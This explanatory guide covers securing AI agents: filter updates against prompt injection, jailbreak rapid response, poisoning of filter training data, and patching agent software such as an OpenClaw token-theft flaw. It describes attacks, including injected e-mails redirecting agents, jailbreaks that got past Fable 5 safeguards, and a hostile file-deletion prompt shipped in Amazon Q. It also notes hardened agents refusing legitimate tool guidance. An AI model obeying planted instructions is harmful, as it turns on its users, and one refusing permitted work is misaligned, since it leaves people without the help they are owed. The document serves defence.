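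OpenClaw's daily rescan covers the skills on the marketplace but sets no maximum age for the definitions on an operator's own machines. Under the retailer's earlier rule, an agent loses write access after 24 hours without confirmed updates. A stricter limit, perhaps six hours, makes sense for new installations because postponing one causes almost no disruption. A recent definition date doesn't prove that the scanner works, but the security team can check that separately with a harmless test file.

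If a scan flags an installed skill, the retailer should disable it on all 400 instances and keep a copy for examination. If the skill proves malicious, the identity team should cancel every key it could have reached, and staff should check the order server's log for changes that no customer requested. The retailer should also restore the affected machines to a known-good state, because deleting the skill may not end the attacker's access. Unit 42 describes early malicious skills on ClawHub that left the attacker with access after the user had removed them.

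The security team should review possible false alarms quickly, because quarantine also interrupts legitimate work. If 3% of the 20,000 daily requests come with a PDF, disabling the PDF skill sends 600 requests a day to staff. At two minutes each, that is 20 hours of work. A named person on the team, other than whoever asked for the skill, should therefore decide within a few hours whether the alarm is false.

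Pandey and colleagues use a sensible rule for such decisions in their own research. A more severe verdict generally takes effect automatically, but a less severe one waits for a human reviewer. If the retailer's reviewer clears the skill, the exception should apply only to the reviewed hash, so that the next version goes through the same checks. The retailer should also report the mistake to the scanner's supplier, or the next update may flag the same file again.

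## Updating the filters that detect hostile instructions

The injection filter looks for the hostile text that a malware scanner misses. Like the scanner, it needs regular updates, but suppliers have to produce them differently.

### Why hostile text has no signature

Malware definitions work because attackers reuse files or parts of them. But an attacker can reword a prompt injection in seconds, translate it into Zulu, or encode it in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The new version has a different hash and may share no words with the original, yet a capable model may still understand it.

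Hostile instructions are often worded like ordinary requests. "Please send order 7714 to my office" is a normal request from the customer who placed the order but an attack from anyone else. The filter also can't flag every instruction, because agents need some of them. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool's reply that tells the agent to enter a code sent to its inbox.

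Developers train a classifier on thousands of examples labelled hostile or harmless. It can catch new wording if the text resembles the hostile examples. It does worst on attacks unlike anything in its training data, so it needs updates.

### From a score to an action

The harness runs each incoming text through the filter before adding it to the prompt. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter built on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The filter splits the text into word fragments, converts each fragment into a list of numbers and passes the lists through 12 layers. A final layer turns the result into a score.

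Thresholds then turn the score into an action. Suppose the retailer's filter scores text from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). The harness could pass anything below 0.5 to the agent as usual. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the agent could read the message and draft a reply, but staff would have to make any changes. Above 0.9, the harness would withhold the text and send it to the security team. The retailer should choose its thresholds by testing them on its own e-mail, because a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack only if the supplier has calibrated the scores that way.

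Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this tradeoff for the classifiers that stop people from using the Claude Fable 5 model for cyberattacks. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless, with a larger "safety margin" than for any earlier model. A blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user is notified.

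Those classifiers check for harmful requests from the user and harmful output from the model. Some users try to get past them with jailbreaks, prompts written to evade a model's safeguards. An injection filter checks for instructions that someone else has planted in the material an agent reads. Both kinds of filter use scores and thresholds in the same way, but most published research on updating them concerns jailbreaks. These findings may not fully apply to injection filters, because a jailbreak usually asks for something plainly harmful, while an injection may ask only for something that looks ordinary, such as a change of address.

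### When attacks are rare

Suppose the retailer's filter checks 100,000 documents a day, including e-mails, attachments, tool replies and saved notes, and 10 of them are hostile. If the filter catches 90% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%, it will flag nine hostile documents and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The security team then has about 1,009 alarms to review, and fewer than one in 100 is real.

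| Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Alarms a day | Real attacks among them | Review time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | about 1,009 | 9 | 34 hours |
| 100% | 1% | about 1,010 | 10 | 34 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | about 109 | 9 | 3.6 hours |
| 70% | 0.1% | about 107 | 7 | 3.6 hours |

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the workload by almost 90%, while catching every attack would barely change it. Raising the threshold is the easy way to reach that rate, but the filter may then catch only seven attacks instead of nine, so a better filter is needed to reach it and still catch all nine.

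A larger, slower model could also recheck the 1,009 flagged documents before staff read them. If it cleared nine in ten of the harmless ones and kept all the real attacks flagged, staff would again have about 109 to review. However, an attack whose wording barely triggered the filter might well get past the second model.

Because attacks are so rare, overall accuracy is useless for comparing filters. A filter that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of these documents correctly. The retailer should ask for the share of attacks caught and the false alarm rate, both measured at the threshold it intends to use.

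### The rapid response cycle

The usual way to update a filter against a new attack is called rapid response. It has five steps.

1. **Collect.** Someone finds an attack that got past the filter, perhaps in the logs or in a researcher's report.
2. **Generate variants.** A language model writes many similar attacks with different wording and aims.
3. **Retrain.** The developer trains the filter on these variants mixed with harmless text. Without the harmless text, the filter could learn to flag almost everything.
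4. **Test.** The developer runs the new version on attacks and harmless text that it kept out of training, and resets the threshold if the false alarm rate has moved.
5. **Release.** Operators receive the new version and keep the old one in case they need it.

The method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which pointed out that even the best defences against jailbreaks had failed publicly within hours of release, and proposed that developers focus on spotting new attacks and blocking them quickly.

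They tested the idea with six kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each with a guard model checking its input. For each kind, they generated 1,000 variants from a handful of successful attacks, then tested the updated defences on new attacks of the same kind and on altered versions. For example, if the known attacks hid a request in a Caesar cipher, the altered ones used Morse code.

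Of the five defences compared, retraining the guard worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the average success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. Text patterns written by a language model also did well against similar attacks, but they lost much more of their effect against altered ones, as one would expect of a method close to signature matching.

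When Peng and colleagues retrained the guard on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variants. Which model wrote the variants mattered less.

They also adjusted the retrained guard's threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests at the original level, and these refusals rose only slightly in the test. The increase might be somewhat larger for harmless requests from other sources, because those used for training and testing came from the same collection. The original guard had probably never been trained on that collection, so retraining may have helped with it in particular.

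Rapid response depends on somebody noticing the attack and on the first few successes doing limited damage. A single redirected parcel does the retailer little harm. But an injection that gets the agent to e-mail thousands of customer addresses to a stranger does serious harm the first time it works, so the limits on what a deceived agent can do have to cover that case.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI use it

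Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes rapid response in a commercial service, for classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic finds new jailbreaks through a bug bounty (payments to researchers who report them), companies that watch public forums and black markets, and slower monitoring systems that review conversations afterwards and also measure false alarms. It aims to strengthen the classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on the threat.

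Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Ordinary programmers bear this inconvenience even though Anthropic considered the original bypass minor, since less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

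Suppliers can respond more proportionately if they rank reports before retraining. Anthropic has published a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The level depends on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Reviewers can then raise the level but not lower it. The retailer's supplier could use much the same criteria for an injection.

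*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the rapid response loop that OpenAI uses against prompt injection in Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections and let it test each one in a simulator, where it could use the target agent's reasoning to improve the attack. One resulting e-mail made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

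OpenAI then trained the agent's model against these attacks, released the updated model to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. Finding attacks internally lets a developer respond without waiting for a user to be harmed first. The announcement doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

### Detecting unfamiliar attacks automatically

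An operator without a bug bounty or a team of researchers may not notice a new attack for weeks. Yang and colleagues tried to automate the detection of new attacks. They first tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard model from Meta, which caught 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain English. Then they disguised the same requests in three ways. The guard caught 50% of those wrapped in a template of innocent-looking instructions, 20% of those embedded in program code and 12% of those encoded in Base64.

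Their own filter, AdaptiveGuard, looks for text unlike its training data. It represents each text x as a list of numbers, f(x), and measures how far this lies from the average of the safe examples and from the average of the unsafe ones. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here μ is the average the text is being compared with, and Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together, so a departure in an unusual direction counts for more. If a text is far from both averages, AdaptiveGuard treats it as a new kind of attack and trains on it. The training uses a technique called LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

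AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate on a new kind of attack after a median of two update steps (range 2 to 38), each using a single prompt. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. Both took longer to learn attacks in Base64 and Zulu.

Training a filter on new attacks can make it worse at what it learned earlier, so the researchers also measured performance on 954 ordinary prompts. They used the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one figure. AdaptiveGuard kept a score of about 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard-8B. AdaptiveGuard also scored 80% when the researchers retrained all its parameters instead of using LoRA.

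A small filter runs much faster than a large one. AdaptiveGuard took 0.01 seconds to check a prompt, while LlamaGuard-8B took 1.1 seconds. Checking the retailer's 100,000 documents one after another would take about 17 minutes with AdaptiveGuard and about 31 hours with LlamaGuard-8B.

The experiment doesn't test the hardest part of automatic updating, which is telling new attacks from harmless unfamiliar text, because every prompt used for the updates was a real attack. Much of the unfamiliar text in a shop's e-mail is harmless, such as a complaint in a language few customers use. The precision Yang and colleagues report implies that their detector also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. At the same rate, the retailer would get around 3,500 such documents a day, and a filter that learned to treat them all as hostile would soon block real customers. A person should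 label unfamiliar text before the filter trains on it.

The researchers also tested requests typed by users, not instructions hidden in documents, and trained the filter on ordinary prompts of fewer than 100 characters. The two-step recovery is encouraging, but the retailer should therefore not expect the same speed on three-page attachments.

### Training the agent's own model

A developer can train the agent's model to ignore hostile text instead of filtering it, as OpenAI did with Atlas. Dhouib and colleagues published a method for this, RAISED, in October 2026. A frozen copy of the model generates small tasks that require tools, solves them, and writes hostile instructions to insert in the tools' replies. A second copy then trains on the same tasks, with and without the hostile text, to reproduce the response that the frozen copy gave without that text. The training minimises the difference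 between the two copies' probabilities for each next word fragment.

The method is meant to fix a side effect of earlier training, which made some hardened models reluctant to act on anything in a tool's reply. In one example, the user asked the agent to change a password and told it to finish the job alone. The agent could have retrieved the verification code with its tools, but it stopped and asked the user for it. RAISED therefore includes many tasks that the model can finish only by following legitimate guidance from a tool.

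The table gives results for Gemma, an open model from Google, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. PromptGuard 2 is an injection filter, and SecAlign++ is an earlier training method.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% |
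| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

The filter more than halved the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer of its proper tasks when under attack. This is probably because blocking a tool's reply removes both the injection and the information the agent needed.

RAISED looks much better here, but the comparison has two limitations. The researchers used fixed attacks written without reference to the defended model, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting the wording. They also tested PromptGuard 2 as supplied, so the results don't show how well a filter would perform after several rounds of rapid response.

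| | Updating a filter | Hardening the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Whoever maintains the filter, even if the agent's model is hosted elsewhere | Only someone who can train the model |
| Cost | Little training for a small filter, but a check on every document | More training, repeated for each model, but no extra check afterwards |
| Speed | Days to weeks at Anthropic | Depends on training, testing and releasing a new model |
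| Coverage | Any model behind the filter, but only text that the harness sends through it | One model, wherever it runs, against attacks similar enough to those in training |

The retailer cannot apply RAISED to its hosted model. It can ask the supplier what training against prompt injection each version has received, and update its own filter in the meantime. An operator that runs an open model could use both RAISED and a filter, since a hardened model may ignore an injection that the filter missed.

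### Protecting the filter's training data

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attack reports submitted by outsiders can corrupt a filter retrained on them. Bug bounties and customer reports are still worth having because they reveal attacks that nobody inside the company has thought of, but developers should treat each report as untrusted input.

Before developers use a submitted attack report, a reviewer should confirm that the attack works, read a sample of the variants generated from it, and remove any that don't look like attacks. It also helps to limit how much any one source contributes and to record which report each training example came from, so that developers can remove a bad source and retrain the filter.

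Test data should be separate and include nothing from outside reports. For the retailer, a good test set would contain several thousand real customer e-mails that staff have checked, covering different languages, products and file types. The developer should also compare false alarms by language and type of message, because the overall rate may barely change even if the new version starts flagging most e-mails in Polish.

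The previous version should stay ready to run, since retraining a corrupted filter takes longer than switching back to a sound one.

### A release checklist

The supplier normally trains the filter, and the retailer decides whether to install it. Before each update reaches all 400 instances, the retailer's security team should be able to answer yes to every question here.

1. Does the update have a version number, a hash and a note of which attacks it addresses?
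2. Did the supplier vet outside reports before training on them?
3. Does the new version catch variants of the new attack that were not in its training data?
4. Does it still catch the older attacks in the test set?
5. Is the false alarm rate on the retailer's own harmless e-mail acceptable, overall and for each language and document type?
6. Has the team checked the thresholds again? The same text may score 0.6 in one version and 0.8 in the next.
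7. Has the new version run beside the old one on live e-mail for a few hours, producing scores without acting on them, and has someone read the cases where the two disagree?
8. Can staff switch back within minutes, and have they agreed in advance when to do so, for example if alarms double within an hour?
9. After the release, do all 400 instances report the new version to the register?

The number of test cases depends on how small a change the team needs to detect. The same is true when the team tests new models and prompts.

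These checks have to fit with the retailer's rule that an agent loses write access after 24 hours without confirmation that it has the newest filter. An automated test and a few hours of parallel running leave enough time. But if the new version fails and the retailer rejects it, the agents would lose write access. The identity service should therefore accept the previous version for a fixed period, perhaps three days, once a named person has recorded the failure and told the supplier. During an active attack, the team might shorten the parallel run and accept more false alarms for a day or two.

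### When the supplier keeps the filter secret

Suppliers have a reasonable case for keeping the filter secret, because an attacker with a copy could try thousands of phrasings in private and send only one that gets through. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a rapid response system works may design attacks around it. The retailer therefore has no strong claim to the filter's files, its training examples or the details of unfixed attacks.

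A customer can reasonably expect to know what an injection filter is supposed to do. Anthropic published a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block, from ransomware to routine debugging, without releasing the classifiers themselves. A supplier of injection filters could similarly list the languages, file types and kinds of attack that its product covers.

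The retailer should also know when the filter has acted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to make visible the Fable 5 safeguards that limit help with developing advanced language models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Hidden intervention is especially troublesome in an agent because if a supplier silently removes a paragraph from an e-mail or sends the request to a weaker model, the retailer's staff will look for the fault in their own software.

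A contract for a secret filter could reasonably require the following:

- notice of every update, with a version number and a plain description of the change
- a visible record of each block, including the score and the version that produced it
- the share of attacks caught and the false alarm rate at stated thresholds
- the right to run the retailer's own test set against a new version before it takes effect
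- test results from an independent body that has had access to the filter
- a maximum time for responding to reported attacks and false alarms
- continued access to the previous version for an agreed period

Independent testing of a confidential filter is practical. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5, and Anthropic reports that its researchers found both extremely strong. A small retailer can't get that kind of testing on its own, but a supplier could commission one test and share the results with all its customers.

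The right to run its own tests is probably the most valuable item for the retailer. It could run each version of the filter on a few thousand saved e-mails and a few hundred known injections to see how that version performs on the retailer's traffic, even if the supplier discloses nothing about how the filter works. The retailer should change some of the injections regularly and keep some test cases private, because a supplier that has every test case could train the filter to pass them.

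## Patching the software around the model

The harness runs the injection filter, so an attacker who takes over the harness can switch off the filter, the sandbox and any limits on tools. Flaws in the harness, its libraries, the skills and the tool servers are mostly ordinary software flaws, which a patch can remove completely, unlike prompt injection. It is harder to get the patch onto every machine before attackers exploit the flaw, without breaking the agent or installing something more harmful than the flaw.

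### The OpenClaw flaw CVE-2026-25253

OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose skill marketplace had so much malware, includes a gateway. This is a program that holds the agent's settings and carries out commands. Users manage it through a control page in their browser, which stores a token that works like a password. In early February 2026, a flaw in that page became public as CVE-2026-25253. (CVE is the international catalogue of known software flaws.) The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), explains the attack:

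1. The user has logged in to the control page, so the browser holds the token.
2. The user clicks a crafted link or visits a malicious website, which opens the control page with the address of a gateway that the attacker runs.
3. The control page doesn't check the address. It connects as soon as it loads and sends the token.
4. The attacker uses the token to connect to the user's real gateway, where he can change the sandbox settings and tool policies and run commands on the computer.

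The attack works even when the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, because the victim's browser makes the connection for the attacker. Many people use this setting, which normally keeps strangers out.

Version 2026.1.29 fixes the flaw by making users confirm a new gateway address before the page connects. The Hacker News (2026) dates the release to 30 January, while Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives 29 January. The CVE record, as copied by GCVE (2026), dates from 1 February and gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The patch was therefore available two or three days before the CVE record explaining why operators needed it.

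The maintainers' advisory is the best place to start, because some descriptions of the flaw are unreliable. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, attributes it to a web address that returns stored keys to anyone who requests them. That doesn't match the CVE record or the advisory, and an operator who blocked that address would still have been vulnerable.

OpenClaw has leaked gateway credentials in other ways. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), published in March, describes a Mac app that put the token and password into a web address. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), published in July, describes a function that could forward gateway credentials to a model-supplied address on the same machine. Anyone who installed the January patch and then stopped updating would have missed both fixes.

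### Why the exposure counts differ

Several companies scan the internet for OpenClaw control pages, and their totals range from under 20,000 to more than 135,000.

| Count | Who counted, and when | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | Censys, 31 January 2026 | Control pages recognised by their title |
| About 17,500 | Hunt.io, 3 February | Control pages recognised by their title |
| 24,034 | SecurityScorecard, first search | Control pages recognised by their title |
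| 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, end of the study | Installations recognised by their browser icon |
| 28,663 | SecurityScorecard, same study | Separate internet addresses |
| 12,812 | SecurityScorecard, same study | Installations open to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands |
| More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's running count, in later press reports | Exposed installations |

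The counts differ partly because they were made at different times and with different methods. Censys, in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, tracked growth from about 1,000 installations to over 21,000 in less than a week, so a count made a few days later could easily be much higher. SecurityScorecard's total rose from 24,034 to 40,214 while it was switching from page titles to icons, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was real growth. Hunt.io found that a scan limited to the default ports (the numbered channels on which a program listens) would miss about half of the installations.

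The companies also counted different things. One internet address can host several installations, and an exposed installation isn't necessarily vulnerable. Censys notes that most of the pages it reached still prompted for a token. The best hint about patching comes from the page titles Hunt.io found. On 3 February, 68.9% still read "Clawdbot Control", although the project had dropped that name on 27 January. Most of those installations were probably running software from before the fix.

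Even a perfect internet scan would miscount the installations vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, because it would include patched ones and miss vulnerable ones on laptops that accept no outside connections. The exposure counts show how many people put a powerful agent on the public internet, and how quickly, but an operator can find its own vulnerable copies only through an inventory. For this reason, runZero's *Latest OpenClaw vulnerability* recommends searching the software inventory.

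### Patch deadlines in 2026

The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026), which sets how quickly federal civilian agencies must fix flaws. It replaces two earlier directives, whose deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

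The new deadline depends on whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether the affected system is reachable from a public network, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether success would give them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations, condensed here.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
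|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not on the list, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| On the list, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| On the list, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

CISA rated CVE-2026-25253 as not automatable, with total impact and a published proof of concept. An agency with an OpenClaw gateway on the public internet would therefore have 14 days to patch it, or three if the flaw were on the KEV list. If the gateway accepted only local connections and the flaw wasn't on the list, the agency would be allowed to wait for the next major upgrade, but waiting would be a mistake because the attack works on such gateways too.

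Operators of agents should read "exposed" more broadly than the directive defines it. The retailer's machines may sit behind a firewall, but they process e-mail from anyone. If an e-mail can trigger a flaw in the PDF reader or the harness, that flaw is exposed to strangers.

The deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, though CISA already sets short ones for particular flaws. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The number of successful attacks was still unclear.

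Agencies may not be able to keep up. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median fix took 43 days. CISA has responded by asking for less work overall. At one large agency it examined, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CISA officials told reporters they had rejected a 24-hour deadline because they wanted one agencies could meet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet even the three-day deadline.

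The directive doesn't bind private companies, and the law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), worries that people will mistake it for a schedule that everyone should follow. The firm adds that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before they reach the list, or flaws with no patch. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) explains that the directive concentrates on the edge of the network because, as CISA acknowledges, intruders who are already inside tend to use valid credentials and weak settings instead of software flaws. A thief could use an agent's keys in the same way, and patching won't prevent it.

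The UK's Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to fix any serious flaw, exposed or not. The November 2023 version of the Australian Signals Directorate's Essential Eight allows 48 hours for flaws in online services if the vendor rates them critical or a working exploit exists. For the retailer, 14 days is a sensible maximum for serious flaws, with a much shorter limit for the few that attackers can use immediately.

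### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

The security company VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which is longer than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analysed the 495 flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of them on or before the day their CVE entries were published, compared with 28.93% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

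The fuller breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is more useful for setting deadlines. Of the 495 flaws, 304 (61%) had no known exploitation until more than a month after publication, so an operator who always patched within 31 days would have been in time for those. Another 75 were first known to be exploited between one and 31 days after publication, and faster patching makes a difference for these. For most of the rest, no patching routine would have been fast enough, and the operator would have depended on its sandbox, narrow permissions and logs.

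*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's Mandiant, estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Mandiant's mean isn't comparable with VulnCheck's median, because Mandiant measures from the release of the patch and VulnCheck from the CVE entry, and because a few flaws that spies used in secret for months can pull a mean below zero.

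Attackers now also target AI software. Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. Attackers used two of these to break into Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, then collected credentials, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency and tried to reach other machines. Neither flaw was on CISA's KEV list when he wrote. VulnCheck saw attacks on its own decoy machines using 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. A company that waits for a flaw to appear on the KEV list before patching urgently will sometimes patch after attacks have begun.

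Treating every notice as an emergency would exhaust a security team. The number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited 14.

### The routine, from notice to rollback

The routine has the same steps for the harness, libraries, skills and tool servers, but the details differ.

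| Part | How the retailer learns of a flaw | What it tests before release | What it keeps to go back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Maintainers' advisories and release notes | Typical orders, default instructions, sandbox and deny rules | Previous release with its settings |
| Libraries | Automatic comparison of the bill of materials with a vulnerability database | The build and the harness's own tests | List of exact library versions from the last build |
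| Public skills | Usually no notice, so a weekly look at the author's repository | The same scans and reading as for a new skill | Saved copy of the previous version |
| In-house skills and order server | Library comparison and staff reports | Permission checks on sample orders | Previous build |
| E-mail tool server | Vendor's notices | Tool descriptions against the saved hash, then test messages | Previous version, if the vendor still offers it |

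The retailer can automate most of the work of **learning of the flaw**, because databases such as OSV list the affected versions in a form that a program can compare with the register. Names are a common problem. OpenClaw had three names within a week, and the OSV entry for its flaw lists the package as "clawdbot", so a search for "openclaw" could miss it. The register should therefore include former names. Relying only on the US National Vulnerability Database is also unwise. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, since April 2026 NIST has prioritized KEV flaws, software used in the federal government and critical software when adding severity scores and other details. A flaw in an obscure library used by an agent may therefore have an entry but no score from NIST.

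**Judge its urgency.** The retailer could use three classes:

- within 24 hours, if attackers are already using the flaw, or if a working exploit is public and would give them control of the harness or its keys
- within 14 days, for other flaws that score 7 or more or have no score
- with the next monthly update, for the rest

CVE-2026-25253, the OpenClaw flaw, would have been in the 24-hour class. If the team is unsure how to class a flaw, it can look up the flaw's EPSS score, a daily estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit it within 30 days. On 11 October 2026, more than eight months after the fix, the OpenClaw flaw's score in GCVE's copy of the record was 24%, higher than the scores of nearly 98% of known flaws.

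When there is no patch, the team has to remove the opportunity to exploit the flaw. It might disable the affected skill, block a network address, make the agents' keys read-only or stop the agents. The team should set an end date for any such measure and check weekly for a patch.

After a patch, an hour or two in a test environment is enough to see whether the agent starts, completes sample orders and still refuses forbidden ones. The team should also compare the settings and default instructions from before and after the patch. If the instructions have changed, the team should also test the agent's behaviour, as it would after a change of model.

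**Release to a few instances.** Suppose the retailer starts with four of its 400 instances, which together handle about 33 address changes in four hours. If the new version ruins one change in ten, the retailer has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure in that time (1 − 0.9^33). If it ruins one in 100, the chance is 28%, rising to 87% after a full day of 200 changes. A short trial therefore reliably catches only frequent faults. That is good enough for an urgent fix, but a routine release can run on the four instances for several days.

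The remaining agents then get the patch in groups, and the rollout stops automatically if errors or refused actions rise above an agreed level. Spreading each group across different machines and types of customer helps keep agents that share an unusual configuration from all failing at once.

Installing a patch doesn't replace a program that is already running, so each instance has to restart and report the version in memory, not the one on disk. The register should show 400 confirmations. Any instance that has not reported by the deadline loses its key to the order server, as does any unregistered copy.

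A patch also doesn't remove an attacker who got in earlier, as CISA warns in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. In the OpenClaw case, a token stolen on 28 January might well have kept working after the update, so users needed to replace their tokens as well as install the new version. They also needed to check whether anyone had changed their sandbox settings.

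The retailer should keep the old version so that it can go back if the new one fails. Going back also restores the old flaw, so the retailer should do this only with another protection in place, such as read-only keys, and a deadline for trying the update again.

### Measuring exposure in instance-days

One instance that stays vulnerable for one day adds one instance-day of exposure. The retailer can use this measure to compare ways of releasing a patch.

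Suppose the retailer asks the teams in charge of its 400 instances to update when convenient, and half of the unpatched remainder do so every three days. After t days, the number still exposed is

N(t) = 400 × (1/2)^(t/3)

After three days, 200 instances are still exposed, falling to 100 after six days and 25 after 12. Total exposure over the whole period is 400 × 3 / ln 2, or about 1,730 instance-days.

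If the retailer instead enforces the update and spreads it evenly over 24 hours, the average instance waits half a day. Total exposure is 400 × 0.5 = 200 instance-days, a reduction of 88%.

That version leaves no time for tests. A more realistic schedule might be to test for four hours, run a trial on four instances for another four, and then update the other 396 at an even rate over the remaining 16 hours.

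| Method | Exposed after one day | Exposed after 12 days | Total instance-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone updates on the last day of a 14-day deadline | 400 | 400 | 5,600 |
| Half the remainder updates every three days | 317 | 25 | 1,730 |
| Enforced, with tests and a trial | 0 | 0 | 265 |
| Enforced, spread evenly over 24 hours | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Testing adds only 65 instance-days here, while the retailer saves about 1,500 by not leaving the timing to each team. Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for people to act, and only a small part comes from careful testing, the usual excuse for slow patching.

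The measure counts every day and every instance equally, which isn't quite right. The danger usually rises when somebody publishes an exploit. And if all the instances share a memory store, an attacker may need to compromise only one, so the last 25 to be patched matter nearly as much as the first 375.

### When the update itself is hostile

If the new version is malicious, the enforced rollout will install it on every one of the retailer's machines within a day.

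In July 2025, an attacker got a hostile prompt into the open-source repository of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon then published the prompt to users in version 1.84.0 of the agent's Visual Studio Code extension. The prompt was an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. In security bulletin AWS-2025-015, Amazon blamed a build-system token with too many permissions and said that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running. It released a clean version, 1.85.0, about a week after 1.84.0.

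Users escaped harm because the attacker made a mistake, not because any protection worked. The hostile part was written in plain English, so malware definitions would probably have missed it. It came from the real publisher through the normal channel, and the most diligent users, who updated on the first day, received it first.

### Signatures and forced downgrades

A signed release lets the retailer check who published a file. The maintainer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. The retailer's update program verifies the signature with the matching public key and refuses the file if even one character has changed. This stops an attacker who breaks into a download site or intercepts the connection, but doesn't have the private key, from getting an altered file accepted.

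Signing wouldn't have helped with Amazon Q, because Amazon itself built and published the bad version. To prevent that kind of attack, the developer needs narrow permissions for its build system and a second person to approve every change. The retailer can ask for a signed record of which source code went into each release. Its own reviewers can then compare two versions and ask about changes that the release notes don't mention, such as a new instruction to delete files, which is easy to spot in a comparison.

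An attacker who can't forge a signature might reuse an old one. Version 2026.1.28 of OpenClaw has the token flaw, and a genuine signature on it would stay valid after the fix came out. If an attacker can get a machine to "update" to that version, the flaw comes back. The update program should therefore record the highest version it has installed and reject anything lower.

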